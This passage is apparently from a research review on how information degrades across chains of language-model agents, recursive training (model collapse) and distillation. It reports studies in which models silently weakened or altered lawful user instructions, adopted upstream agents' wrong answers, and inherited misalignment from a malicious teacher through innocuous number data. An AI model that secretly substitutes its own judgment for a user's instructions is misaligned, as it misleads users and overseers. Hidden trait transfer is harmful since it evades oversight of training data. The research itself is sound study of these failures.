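With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the relay, every format kept at least 97.3% of the facts after six hops, and prose with the copying instruction kept all of them. Free prose lost a little at each hop. In the other formats, any losses occurred mainly when the model first put the brief into the required format. Asking the model to identify the most urgent item before passing on each message made the messages longer but had no detectable effect on accuracy.

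A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did much worse. The table shows the percentage of facts whose exact wording was still in the message.

| Format | After one hop | After six hops |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with copying instruction | 94.7 | 81.5 |
| Free prose | 87.3 | 70.7 |
| JSON | 84.2 | 80.0 |
| Subject–relation–object statements | 83.0 | 64.5 |
| Labels and values | 72.5 | 59.3 |

The small model lost many facts when it converted the brief to JSON but few afterwards. Zeng suggests that the fixed fields give each fact a stable place in the message. In three of the formats, scores based on the questions were 3–5 points lower than scores based on exact wording, which suggests that some names and numbers survived while the connections between them were lost, as in the story of the lorry and the rock.

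Zeng also introduced a mistake on purpose. After the third hop, a program replaced the task owner's name with another plausible name, such as "Hassan Petrov" for "Felix Okafor". The small model then continued both the original and the altered chains for three more hops. Depending on the format, the wrong name survived in 83–100% of the altered chains, and the right name survived in 86–100% of the originals. The mistake had no detectable effect on the other eleven facts.

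Zeng concludes that a structured format preserves whatever it receives, including errors. The model had no way to spot this error, because no other fact in the brief showed who the owner was. The experiment shows some information being lost and some being copied faithfully, but it can't reveal a pull toward a prior, since neither name is much more predictable than the other. A more informative test would replace an ordinary deadline with an absurd one in some chains and do the reverse in others. If the model changed absurd deadlines into ordinary ones more often than the other way round, its expectations would be affecting the message.

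### Repeating a text and transforming it

Zeng attributes the difference between such results to the task. A model that only has to repeat a message can copy most of it, while one that splits a ledger by category has to decide where every entry belongs. Laban and colleagues' results support this. Edits that reorganized a whole document were harder than local changes, and scores were lower when the edits varied, apparently because each new kind of edit brings its own mistakes. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 at the end when it repeated one pair of edits ten times, compared with 66.9 when the edits varied.

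But the experiments also used texts of different lengths. Zeng's messages averaged less than 200 tokens with the strong model, whereas most documents in DELEGATE-52 had between 2,000 and 5,000, and each came with 8,000–12,000 tokens of related material that the model didn't need. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 documents of 1,000 tokens, it scored 96.1 after six edits, close to Zeng's result after six hops. With documents of 10,000 tokens, it scored 83.0 after six edits and 59.9 after 20. The two scoring methods aren't equivalent, but the results mostly agree for short texts over the same number of hops. To isolate the effect of transformation, researchers would need to compare copying with editing, using the same model and the same long documents.

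Transformation can also push a chain's conclusions in one direction. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent writes a neutral report of a political claim, another evaluates the report, and a third gives a verdict from the evaluation alone. The 500 claims were split equally among five ratings, from wildly false to mostly true. The pipeline rated 62.8% half true and 28.6% barely true.

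The evaluator's instruction determined much of this lean, and the model's own expectations may have contributed little, even though the result looks like a retreat to a cautious default. When Fernandez instructed the evaluator to look for reasons to believe each claim, the verdicts moved toward "mostly true" and "true". An evaluator that weighed both sides produced mostly "half true".

### Passing on what an agent has worked out

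In these experiments, the first text already contains everything the chain needs to preserve. Agents on long jobs must also pass on things they discovered themselves, such as why a program crashes. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) used 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules to measure how much of this knowledge survives.

In one world, the agent has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials, using states such as dim or blinking. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move. If the agent takes too long, everything stops. The agent has to work all this out by trial and error.

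An agent earns zero to five marks in each attempt, called a life. The layout and starting values change between lives, so only the rules help, not memorized moves. Every world's rules fit into a note of 300 characters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Liu used to check the worlds, reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with such a note and 0.6% without one, so an agent that fails lacks knowledge of the rules rather than skill.

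Liu had a single agent play eight lives, remembering everything, and compared it with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. In the chain, each agent received a 300-character note from its predecessor, played, and wrote a new note for its successor. All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had in its fourth life. For the other two, it matched the single agent's second or third life. Tessler's chains of people, which inspired the experiment, had kept up with individual players much better.

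The loss ranged from 19% (GPT-6 Astra) to 48% (GPT-5.6 Luna) of what the single agent had gained from experience. But a model that learns more doesn't always pass on a larger share. GPT-6 Luna learned less than GPT-5.6 Luna and lost only 30%.

### One summary or a summary of summaries

A chain of notes differs from a single agent in three ways. The agent changes, its successor gets only 300 characters, and each writer has seen only one life and an earlier note. Liu separated these effects by adding two more kinds of chain. In one, the writer can read the full record of all earlier lives first, but the next agent still gets only 300 characters. In the other, the next agent gets the full record and no note. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks over the last four lives, in the ten worlds where its ordinary chain lost the most.

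| What the player has | What the note is based on | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every life | No note | 4.24 |

The first two rows use the same length limit, request and kind of player, and differ only in what the writer could read. The gap of 1.82 marks between them is therefore the loss from writing each summary from the previous summary. The next gap, 0.82 marks, is the loss from condensing the full record into one note. The last two rows are almost equal, so a new agent can use the record about as well as the agent that was there throughout.

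Writing from the record therefore recovered 1.82 of the 2.59 marks that the ordinary chain had lost, or 70%. It recovered 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, because Terra also lost a lot when it summarized the full record once.

The 70% and 82% figures come from the worlds with the largest losses, and choosing worlds this way partly selects unlucky chains. A chain with different luck would do better in those worlds even if access to the record made no difference. Using all 56 worlds avoids this problem, and across them writing from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or 61%.

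### Why the notes stop improving

A second model compared each note with the list of rules for its world. In GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary chains, the share of rules that were correct in the notes rose from 30% after the first life to 50% by the fifth, and then stayed there. A rule that was correct in one note was also correct in the next 89% of the time, while a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time.

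These rates explain roughly where the notes stop improving. Suppose every rule is either correct or missing, a correct rule drops out 11% of the time, and a missing one is correctly added 14% of the time. In the long run, 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11), or 56%, of the rules would be correct. Discoveries and losses balance at that level, so we can infer little from it about what the model expected of the world.

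Liu's explanation is that a note contains conclusions, while some rules take several lives to discover. In the world with the dials, one agent might see a lamp blink while a dial is in a certain position. It can't tell from a single life that this matters, so it leaves the observation out of its note. The next agent sees another combination and leaves that out too. An agent with both observations could compare them and discover the rule, but neither was passed on.

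The losses fit this explanation. The chain lost 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol solved within two lives when it kept its memory, and 1.01 marks in the 23 worlds that it solved after the fourth life or never solved.

Better instructions barely helped. In the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary chain lost the most, that chain scored 1.65 marks. Asking the writer to list what it had confirmed, ruled out or left open gave 1.57, and asking it to revise the old note gave 1.98. Lengthening the note to 1,500 characters helped much more, raising the score to 3.83, probably because there was room for observations that nobody yet understood. Doubling the length again brought no further gain.

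Liu connects these results to the theory of iterated learning, in which chains lose evidence and drift toward what the learners expect. The experiment supports the loss of evidence but not the drift. Its design makes most prior knowledge useless, because the worlds use invented words and a rule learned elsewhere is unlikely to apply. In GPT-6.1 Sol's later notes, only 6% of the rules were wrong, while many more were missing.

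The chain also moved away from the default. Without a note, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.96 marks across all the worlds, while agents late in the chain averaged 3.77. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, because every agent here plays the game itself and so adds new evidence.

Models may still have general expectations about how games work, for example that a blinking lamp is a warning. If the same false claim about a world kept appearing in separate chains, shared expectations would be a likely cause. Ordinary mistakes would be the simpler explanation if the false claims differed from chain to chain.

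### Showing later stages the original problem

Restoring the source is simpler when a job's instructions exist from the start, because they can be supplied again at every stage. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps with mathematics problems. They split the work into stages, such as listing the quantities, planning a solution and calculating the answer. In one version, each stage received only the previous stage's output. In the other, it also received the original problem.

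The largest difference was for Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, whose accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 15.0% to 55.5% when every stage could see the problem. But it solved 79.5% in a single call without any stages, so showing the problem to every stage recovered only part of the lost accuracy. On this benchmark, 17 of the 20 models that ran the same pipeline did clearly better with the problem visible at every stage.

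To check whether the extra text alone had helped, Bu and colleagues ran a version on another benchmark with nearly all the words of the problem replaced by blanks. None of the three models they tested improved. Showing half the problem also barely helped, which makes sense if solving it requires all the conditions.

Much of the loss came from the instruction to the first stage, which asked for a list of "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". Suppose Anna has 12 apples, three times as many as Ben, and the question is how many Ben has. A list of 12, 3 and the question leaves out how the numbers are related, so a later stage might multiply them and answer 36 instead of 4. When Bu and colleagues also asked for "every relationship stated between them", the benefit of restoring the problem fell from 36.5 points to 7.0 for Gemma-3-12B in a three-stage pipeline. The benefit fell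 for all nine models they tested on MATH-500.

The instruction caused the loss of any missing relationship, but the next stage's guess about it could still reflect a prior, since a model might choose the relationship most common in school problems. Researchers can't tell from accuracy whether this happened. They could test for it by giving a model only the list, asking it to reconstruct the problem many times, and checking whether the pipeline's wrong answers match the most common reconstructions.

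It also matters which stage sees the original problem again. In one pipeline, the first stage restated the whole problem and the second condensed it. Showing the original to the second stage lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy by 2.5 points, while showing it to the third raised accuracy by 23.5 points, nearly as much as the 25.0 gained by showing it to every stage. The second stage already had a good restatement and still passed on a condensed version, so only the third stage was missing information. All seven models that Bu and colleagues tested gained more when the third stage saw the original than when the second did.

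Bu and colleagues tested only open-weight models with up to 24 billion parameters, almost entirely on mathematics. Their results suggest a smaller effect on the one other task they could measure cleanly. A business report may still be usable with a condition missing, which is often not true of a mathematics problem.

### When a wrong message outweighs the evidence

A model may not rely on the source even when it has access to it. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions along with the passages or database descriptions needed to answer them. Each model answered with and without a message from an upstream agent, usually GPT-4o mini, that had already attempted the question.

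Models answered correctly on their own in 2,667 cases. After reading the upstream message, they gave a wrong answer in 297 of those cases, or 11.1%. The rate was 32% in the worst combination of model and benchmark. The upstream answer was right in many of the 2,667 cases, so a wrong message must cause errors more often than the overall rate suggests.

Models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason, so Gong and colleagues also had them reconsider without a message from the upstream agent. On the database task, GPT-4o mini abandoned 2 correct answers when it reconsidered alone and 17 when it saw the message. In 77 of the 82 harmful changes they examined closely, the model had adopted the upstream agent's wrong answer.

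The receiving model is copying the wrong answer from the message, not drifting toward its own prior, because it would have answered correctly given only the evidence. It tended to cite the relevant evidence before giving the wrong answer. Neither describing the message as unverified tool output nor letting the model answer before it saw the message made a significant difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others.

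Hiding upstream messages from a model that had its own evidence lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 points when the upstream answer was right. Across all questions, the benefits and harms of hiding messages almost cancelled out. For a filter that removes suspicious messages to break even on the database task, where 61% of upstream answers were wrong, about two-thirds of the messages it removed would have to be wrong. On a benchmark where 13% of upstream answers were wrong, 94% of the removed messages would have to be wrong.

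Gong and colleagues studied only one handover at a time. In a longer chain, an agent that adopts a mistake could pass it on to the next agent, as with the copied cheats in Vaid's teams.

### Changes that lean one way

Signs of a lean are clearer in tasks that leave room for style or judgment. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured how three models changed 13 features of writing style in personal stories. When asked to improve a story, the models shifted these features by an average of 1.11 standard deviations. When asked only to rewrite it, they shifted them by an average of 1.16, and every feature moved in the same direction as before. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average to 0.76, but 85% of the features still moved the same way.

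The request to improve the text therefore can't be the cause. The models seem to apply a default style even when prompted not to. The study covers only one rewrite, so it doesn't show whether further rewrites would add to the shift or whether the text is already close to the default after the first.

A model's leanings can also change the substance of delegated work. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business instructions, such as writing up negotiated payment terms, and recorded how often they weakened or altered an instruction without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%.

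All the models had the same instructions, so the large difference must come from the models themselves. This makes AlShikh's result better evidence of a model's own dispositions than anything in the relay experiments. When challenged over four turns about 65 of these changes, Claude said it had substituted its own judgment in about three-quarters of cases. This adds little evidence, because a model under repeated questioning may accept a false explanation.

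More capable models seem to lose less information by accident, at least in the experiments by Zeng and by Laban and colleagues. AlShikh's results don't suggest the same for changes that look deliberate, since two of the strongest public models made the most such changes. In a chain, an agent that received softened payment terms could not know what the parties had agreed.

### Building a pipeline

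The most useful step is to keep the original material and show it to the stages that need it. If the brief is fixed, any stage that works from a condensed message should also receive the original brief, and the stage that writes the condensed message should be asked to preserve relationships as well as facts. Rules should be kept outside the summary so that the software can restore their exact wording.

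For knowledge that builds up during a job, each new summary should be written from the full record where possible. Liu points out that storing the record takes no space in the working agent's context, but the agent that writes the summary still has to read it. In a very long session this is slow and expensive, and the record may not fit into the context window. The best alternative Liu tested is a longer note that includes unexplained observations. Returning to the record after every few summaries might be a good compromise, but nobody has tested it in these worlds.

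The message format matters most when the pipeline includes a weak model. With a strong model, Zeng's instruction to copy every detail preserved slightly more facts than JSON and used about 25% fewer tokens. A weak model in a long chain may do better with fixed fields, especially if a stronger model fills them in first, although Zeng did not test that combination.

Most damage to documents happens in a few large drops, so checks should come after the edits that reorganize the most. After a ledger is split and merged, a short program can confirm that the number of entries and the total are unchanged. This would catch most deletions but miss a payment assigned to the wrong person. To find that error, someone would have to compare the individual entries with the original.

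A reviewer should also say exactly where an error is. In Gong and colleagues' tests, an exact location helped the receiving model more than a general warning did, and a wrong location didn't help at all.

These measures protect information better than the user's intentions. The models in AlShikh's tests changed the instruction even though their context included all of it, so showing it to them again would probably not have been enough. A separate check would have to compare the final draft with the user's request, but a reviewer with the same preferences as the writer might approve the change.

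## Does repeated training on model outputs pull models toward a prior?

In a training chain, each model learns from text the previous one wrote, and researchers call each round a generation. Chance and the models' priors can both change what the models write from one generation to the next, and their effects can look alike.

### Chance and expectation

Sampling alone can remove a rare word. For example, a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next 1,000 words. But *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* shows that this process has no preferred direction. The word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, because runs in which it becomes more common balance those in which it disappears.

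After enough generations, only one option is left. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) states that an option's chance of surviving equals its starting probability. If two spellings start at 70% and 30%, the more common one survives in 70% of runs.

Repeated training on model outputs usually eliminates a rare word even if no model is biased against it, so it is hard to tell whether a prior caused a word to disappear. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes translation systems that stopped producing "présidentes", the French feminine plural of "president", after repeated training. The systems favoured the masculine form in the singular, so a bias toward masculine forms may have removed the word, but chance could also have removed a word this rare.

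A prior gives the drift a direction. One way to represent a prior is with pseudo-counts, imaginary observations that a learner adds to the real ones. Suppose a language has two words for the same thing, and every learner starts with ten pseudo-counts, five for each word. A learner who hears 100 real uses, 90 of them of the first word, estimates that word's share as (90 + 5) / (100 + 10), or 86.4%, and uses the word that often. The next learner's estimate is 83.1% on average. Each generation moves the expected share about 9% of the remaining distance toward the prior's 50%, so the distance halves in about 7 generations. With 10,000 observations per generation and the same ten pseudo-counts, halving the distance takes about 690 generations. Blythe describes a model of this kind.

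Larger samples also reduce random shifts. A word with a 50% share typically shifts by about 5 percentage points per generation with 100 observations, and by about 0.5 with 10,000. In the time the prior takes to halve the distance, these shifts add up to roughly 13 points in either case. More data therefore slows both the pull of the prior and the random drift, but hardly changes their relative size, which depends on the strength of the prior. If the pseudo-counts totalled only 0.2, one of the words would usually disappear by chance, at least temporarily, before the prior had moved the average halfway.

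Repeated runs help distinguish random drift from systematic drift, as they do in relay chains. If the runs all move the same way, the drift is systematic, although the cause may not be a prior.

### What researchers mean by model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made model collapse widely known. A 2023 version of the work distinguishes early collapse, in which models lose rare content, from late collapse, in which their output has little in common with the original data.

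*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) re-examines two results from that version. In one, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on model output. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5–50% above the first model's. Later models wrote more text that was highly probable under the first model, which could be drift toward the first model's habits. They also wrote some text that the first model would never have produced, which looks more like accumulated error.

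The other result concerns a program that fits a bell curve to n numbers, draws n new numbers from the fitted curve, and repeats. The spread shrinks, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that it reaches zero after roughly n rounds. Meanwhile, the centre wanders at random. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the average error grows without limit because of this wandering, not because rare values are lost. *Context Collapse* (2026) argues that what happens in almost every run is more informative than such averages. In almost every run of this program, the centre settles at a random value once the spread is gone.

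Suresh and colleagues also found that the time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. A word that occurred twenty times lasts about ten times as long as one that occurred twice.

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. The definitions include any increase in error, an unlimited increase in error, a loss of variety, a loss of rare cases, and the appearance of content unlike the original data. Two research teams disagreed about whether a graph showed collapse. In the graph, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. One team called this collapse because the error had gone up, and the other disagreed because the error had levelled off.

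None of the eight definitions mentions a prior. A report that a model has collapsed therefore leaves open whether it moved toward anything.

### Keeping the original data

Whether models collapse depends heavily on whether new data replaces the old data or is added to it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and a newly initialized model then learned from it. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on test stories from TinyStories rose with each generation. By the tenth generation, one model was writing sentences such as "It was other." When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell.

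They also proved a limit on the error for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The table shows each error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| What each generation trains on | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| The latest model's output, in a fixed amount | 10 | 100 |
| The latest model's output, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
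| The original data and all later output | 1.5 | 1.6 |

In the third row, the data added at generation i make up 1/i of the total. Their noise adds 1/i² to the squared error, and these additions always total less than π²/6, or about 1.64. The error in the second row keeps growing even though that row uses as much data as the third, so the limit depends on keeping the earlier data.

These errors measure how far estimates are from the truth, but not in which direction. The pseudo-count example shows how keeping the original data affects the pull toward a prior. The first learner estimates a share of 86.4%. The second learner has the original 90 uses of the word plus, on average, another 86.4, out of 200. Its estimate is (176.4 + 5) / 210, again 86.4%. Every later estimate is the same on average, so the prior shifts the estimate only once, as the theory predicts for chains that return to their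 source.

Even when the data was kept, the error rose slowly in an image experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated data does worse than one trained only on real data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the original stories in the language experiment came from models.

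*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. It finds that a model trained only on synthetic text can avoid collapse if the model that produces the text learns only from stable sources.

### Self-training as iterated learning

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory of Bayesian learners to models that learn from their own output. In their account, each learner starts with the same prior and updates it on its predecessor's data. A task or filter then rules out some hypotheses, and the learner uses the most probable remaining one to generate data for the next learner.

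They argue that such a chain settles on a single hypothesis, at a peak of the prior among the hypotheses the filter allows. Their learners pick the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling one, so a slight preference for a hypothesis can grow until the chain always produces it. This would explain how a model's output could become much more extreme than its default.

The claim is too strong for small, noisy samples. With a prior of 0.7 and one data point per hop, the maximizers in the earlier two-hypothesis example never stop switching between A and B. Zhu and Griffiths also warn that neural networks are far from being ideal Bayesian learners, and that ignoring this gap risks turning iterated learning into model collapse.

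Most of Ren and colleagues' tests involve no training. In one, a model sees which combinations of objects switch on a light, writes down a rule, and uses it to invent examples for the next copy of the model in the chain. The researchers created an expectation by renaming one object "screen" and adding a sentence to the prompt about turning the screen off after the experiment. The stronger the expectation, the faster the chains moved toward rules in which the screen was off. When the original examples gave weaker evidence, five of the six versions converged on such rules.

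This is unusually direct evidence, because the researchers changed the expectation and the chains' outputs shifted with it. But the sentence about the screen stayed in the prompt at every step, so the models may have treated it as an instruction.

With an older version of GPT-3.5, the final rule in each chain also explained an average of only 4.8 of the 8 original examples, compared with 7.7 when a program checked each proposed rule against those examples.

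In another test, a model invented acronyms after seeing those from the previous round. Acronyms counted as easy if they were common English words. Easy acronyms made up between 10% and 50% of the starting examples. By the end, they made up 44% in the chains that had started at 10% and more than 92% in all the others. When a filter passed on only hard acronyms, the average share of easy ones rose only from 30% to 35%. No chain started with mostly easy acronyms, so the test shows that the share can rise from a low start but not whether it would fall from a high one.

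In one experiment that did change the weights, a Llama 2 model wrote several answers to each question, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and the Llama model trained on the rankings. Its answers grew longer over repeated rounds, but more slowly when the researchers told the ranking model to prefer concise answers.

Ren and colleagues treat the growth in answer length as amplification of the model's own bias. But a ranking model that scores long answers higher would also make answers longer, even if the model being trained had no bias toward length.

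### Ten generations from the same base

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* reports a larger training experiment with two models from 2023, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The experiment started from 50,000 passages of human writing. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original base model on them. They ran ten generations, with five random seeds in each condition. The table shows the results for Llama, and Mistral's were similar.

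| Measure | Human text | Generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 10 | Generation 10, useful text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic structure | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Different words used | 28,412 | 26,831 | 23,247 | 14,209 | 22,847 |

Systematic structure means that sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. For example, "The nurse sent a letter to Tom" and "A shop sold a bike to the student" both describe a transfer and have the same grammatical pattern.

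This measure rose until the third generation and then fell below its starting point. The paper attributes this pattern to learners' preference for compact systems. That preference makes the language more orderly at first, but when nobody has to understand the text, the simplification continues until useful distinctions disappear.

To test whether the early rise merely reflected the removal of irregularities from human writing, the researchers repeated the experiment with artificial text that was already fully regular. Structure rose from 0.52 to 0.54 by the third generation, then fell to 0.33. The 0.02 rise is weak evidence for another cause, since the final results of the main experiment's five seeds differed by as much as 0.04.

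The effect of filtering is clearer. A larger model checked whether each passage could be used to answer questions, was consistent and survived summarizing, and the researchers kept the best 70%. Structure was still at 0.48 after ten generations, but fell to 0.33 when they kept a random 70% instead. A filter based on a model from another family gave 0.47, so the benefit doesn't depend on one evaluator. These results support the prediction that testing for usefulness at each step preserves structure.

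The strongest evidence that the drift has a direction comes from verbs. By the third generation, models were replacing "wrung" with "wringed", and some tenth-generation text contained "goed". Regular forms also became more common in German and Turkish. All five English runs with Llama ended with a score between 0.85 and 0.89, whereas random drift would have moved some scores up and others down.

The sampling settings could have caused some of the increase in regular forms. The experiment used a temperature of 0.8, which raises the odds between two options to the power 1.25. Even without a prior, ten rounds of sampling at this temperature would turn a 60% share into 98% if the model learned the frequencies perfectly each time. But this would favour whichever form was already more common, and "wrung" is surely more common than "wringed" in human text. Regular forms also increased at a temperature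 of 1, though less, reaching 0.81.

A preference for regular forms is therefore plausible. The paper also describes the endpoint as the model's implicit prior, but it doesn't measure that prior separately. Its published procedure allows a partial check, because the base model writes the first generation's text before the chain's training begins. That text should reflect the model's default when it continues such prompts, and it scored 0.64 for regular verbs, well below the final 0.87. If "prior" means default output, the chain went well past it. The endpoint could still reflect a small preference that each round of training strengthens, as with Ren and colleagues' maximizers.

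The order in which grammatical constructions disappeared is less informative, because chance also removes rare items first. The rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of their diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was Tom who called" disappeared early, which the paper attributes partly to models' difficulty with language that depends on context. But the correlation between how common a construction was and how long it lasted was 0.73, so frequency accounts for about half of the variation.

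The paper interprets a fall in the Zipf exponent α from 1.07 to 0.82 as a narrowing of the distribution, which looks mistaken. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/r^α, where r is its rank from most to least common, so a lower exponent means that the most common words dominate less. The most common word is about 12 times as frequent as the tenth when α is 1.07, and about 7 times as frequent when α is 0.82. The halving of the vocabulary is much better evidence of loss.

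### What a filter can preserve

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* also uses its simple text models to give a theoretical reason why filtering matters. It distinguishes two ways of choosing what enters the shared pool of text that later models learn from.

If model outputs are published unfiltered, the text eventually loses any structure that would make it useful to look several words ahead before choosing the next word, even if some of the models do so. If a filter selects for quality, correctness or novelty, structure that a short-memory model could not produce on its own can survive indefinitely.

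The paper also illustrates how losing information can by itself make a model drift in a particular direction. It trains a model to predict each word from the previous two, first on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and then repeatedly on the model's own output. When a sequence of words disappears, the model falls back on a shorter context, which makes its text more generic. This fallback acts like a prior because it determines what the model writes when it lacks data for the longer context.

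Filtering has drawbacks. When the Conan Doyle model avoided words that would lead to unfamiliar sequences, it could use its full memory for longer, but the text became more repetitive. A filter that accepts only finished proofs or working code also removes failed attempts, which later models might have learned from. These results come from very simple models, and modern language models may behave differently.

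When a filter selects which outputs are used for training, the chain's endpoint may depend more on what the filter selects for than on the model's prior. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to change the filter while holding the model fixed, then do the reverse.

### Starting again or training on

A chain can keep drifting toward a fixed prior only if that prior influences every generation, as the convergence theorem requires. Restarting each generation from the same base model meets this condition because the base model supplies the prior each time. If each generation instead continues from the previous model, that model's posterior becomes the next one's prior.

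In the pseudo-count example, the second learner would then start with its ten pseudo-counts split 86.4% to 13.6%, matching the first learner's estimate. Its estimate and all later ones would each be 86.4% on average. The original expectation of 50% would shift the estimates only once, and nothing would correct the random errors that built up afterwards. A language model that continues training from its predecessor could still drift steadily if the training procedure had a bias, but it would have no fixed starting beliefs to return to.

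Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, compared the two methods in a study of gender bias. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. Then, in each of five rounds, they had the model write new biographies and trained it further on them. The model either continued the opening words of a human biography or wrote a whole biography after seeing three examples.

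Their main measure of bias compares how reliably a model recognizes a profession from men's and women's biographies. The base model scored 10.3, and training on the human biographies raised this to 13.2. The last column gives the final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model trained on the human biographies scored 42.1 on it, while guessing scores about 25.

| Training | How the model wrote biographies | Bias after one round | Highest bias | Bias after five rounds | MMLU |
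|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted | From opening words | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| Restarted | From examples | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3 |
| Continued | From opening words | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Continued | From examples | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

Bias did not move toward the base model's level. In three of the four versions, it ended far above both the base model's level and the level after training on human text. In the fourth, it rose and then fell back, but by then the model scored no better than chance on MMLU, so the fall may reflect general damage rather than a return to the model's prior.

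The models exaggerated existing associations. They became relatively better at recognizing nurses from women's biographies and professors from men's. The result fits the idea that self-training can amplify a preference beyond a model's default, but it doesn't show where the preference came from, since training on the human biographies had already increased the bias before self-training.

The paper describes the restart point as the base model in some places and the human-trained model in others, so it is unclear which prior the restarts kept fixed. The restarted models ended with more bias than either of those models, but restarting limited the damage to general knowledge.

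Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. This is true of the first round with opening words and continued training, when bias rose from 13.2 to 15.8 while MMLU barely changed, but MMLU fell by ten points over the later rounds. Perplexity improved throughout, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only mean that the text became easier to predict.

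Bias also jumped by several points between some rounds, and the study used only one small model. A better test of the prior would use two sets of biographies, one with almost no link between gender and profession and one with a greatly exaggerated link. If the base model's prior determined the result, restarted chains from both sets would end near the level of bias in text the base model writes without examples.

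## Which traits and values pass from teacher to student in distillation?

A student model can pick up a trait that never appears in its training text. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. In their main experiment, a teacher that likes owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers starts to like owls too. The student didn't have this preference before training, so a pull toward its own prior can't explain the change.

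### From owls to numbers and back

The experiment uses two copies of the same model. Researchers give a trait to the first copy, the teacher, by fine-tuning it or using a system prompt such as "You love cats". The teacher then continues lists of numbers, and a filter discards any answer that isn't in the right format. The second copy, the student, trains on the remaining answers without seeing the system prompt. The researchers then ask the student to name its favourite animal.

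In the original number experiments, the filter discarded 23–38% of the answers and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The effect was reliable with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes, but it is less consistent in small open-weight models. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these and found that the probability of a student naming its teacher's animal rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points, with a rise of 9.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.8 for Llama-3-8B.

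Code and step-by-step reasoning can also carry traits, and some of the traits are dangerous. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a student on number sequences from a malicious teacher, and 29.55% of the student's valid responses were then misaligned. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment passed even to students that wrote their own training text while the teacher only scored each token.

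Traits transfer most consistently when the teacher and student come from the same base model. Xie and Hu report that Cloud and colleagues did not observe transfer between different base models. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which traits did transfer between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects. Ordinary language may give different models more in common than lists of numbers do.

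### Why shared starting weights matter

Training changes each weight according to the gradient, which measures how strongly each weight affects the error. A model uses many of the same weights to choose a favourite animal and to continue a list of numbers, so training a teacher to like owls also slightly shifts the numbers it generates. A student that imitates those numbers has to adjust some of the shared weights.

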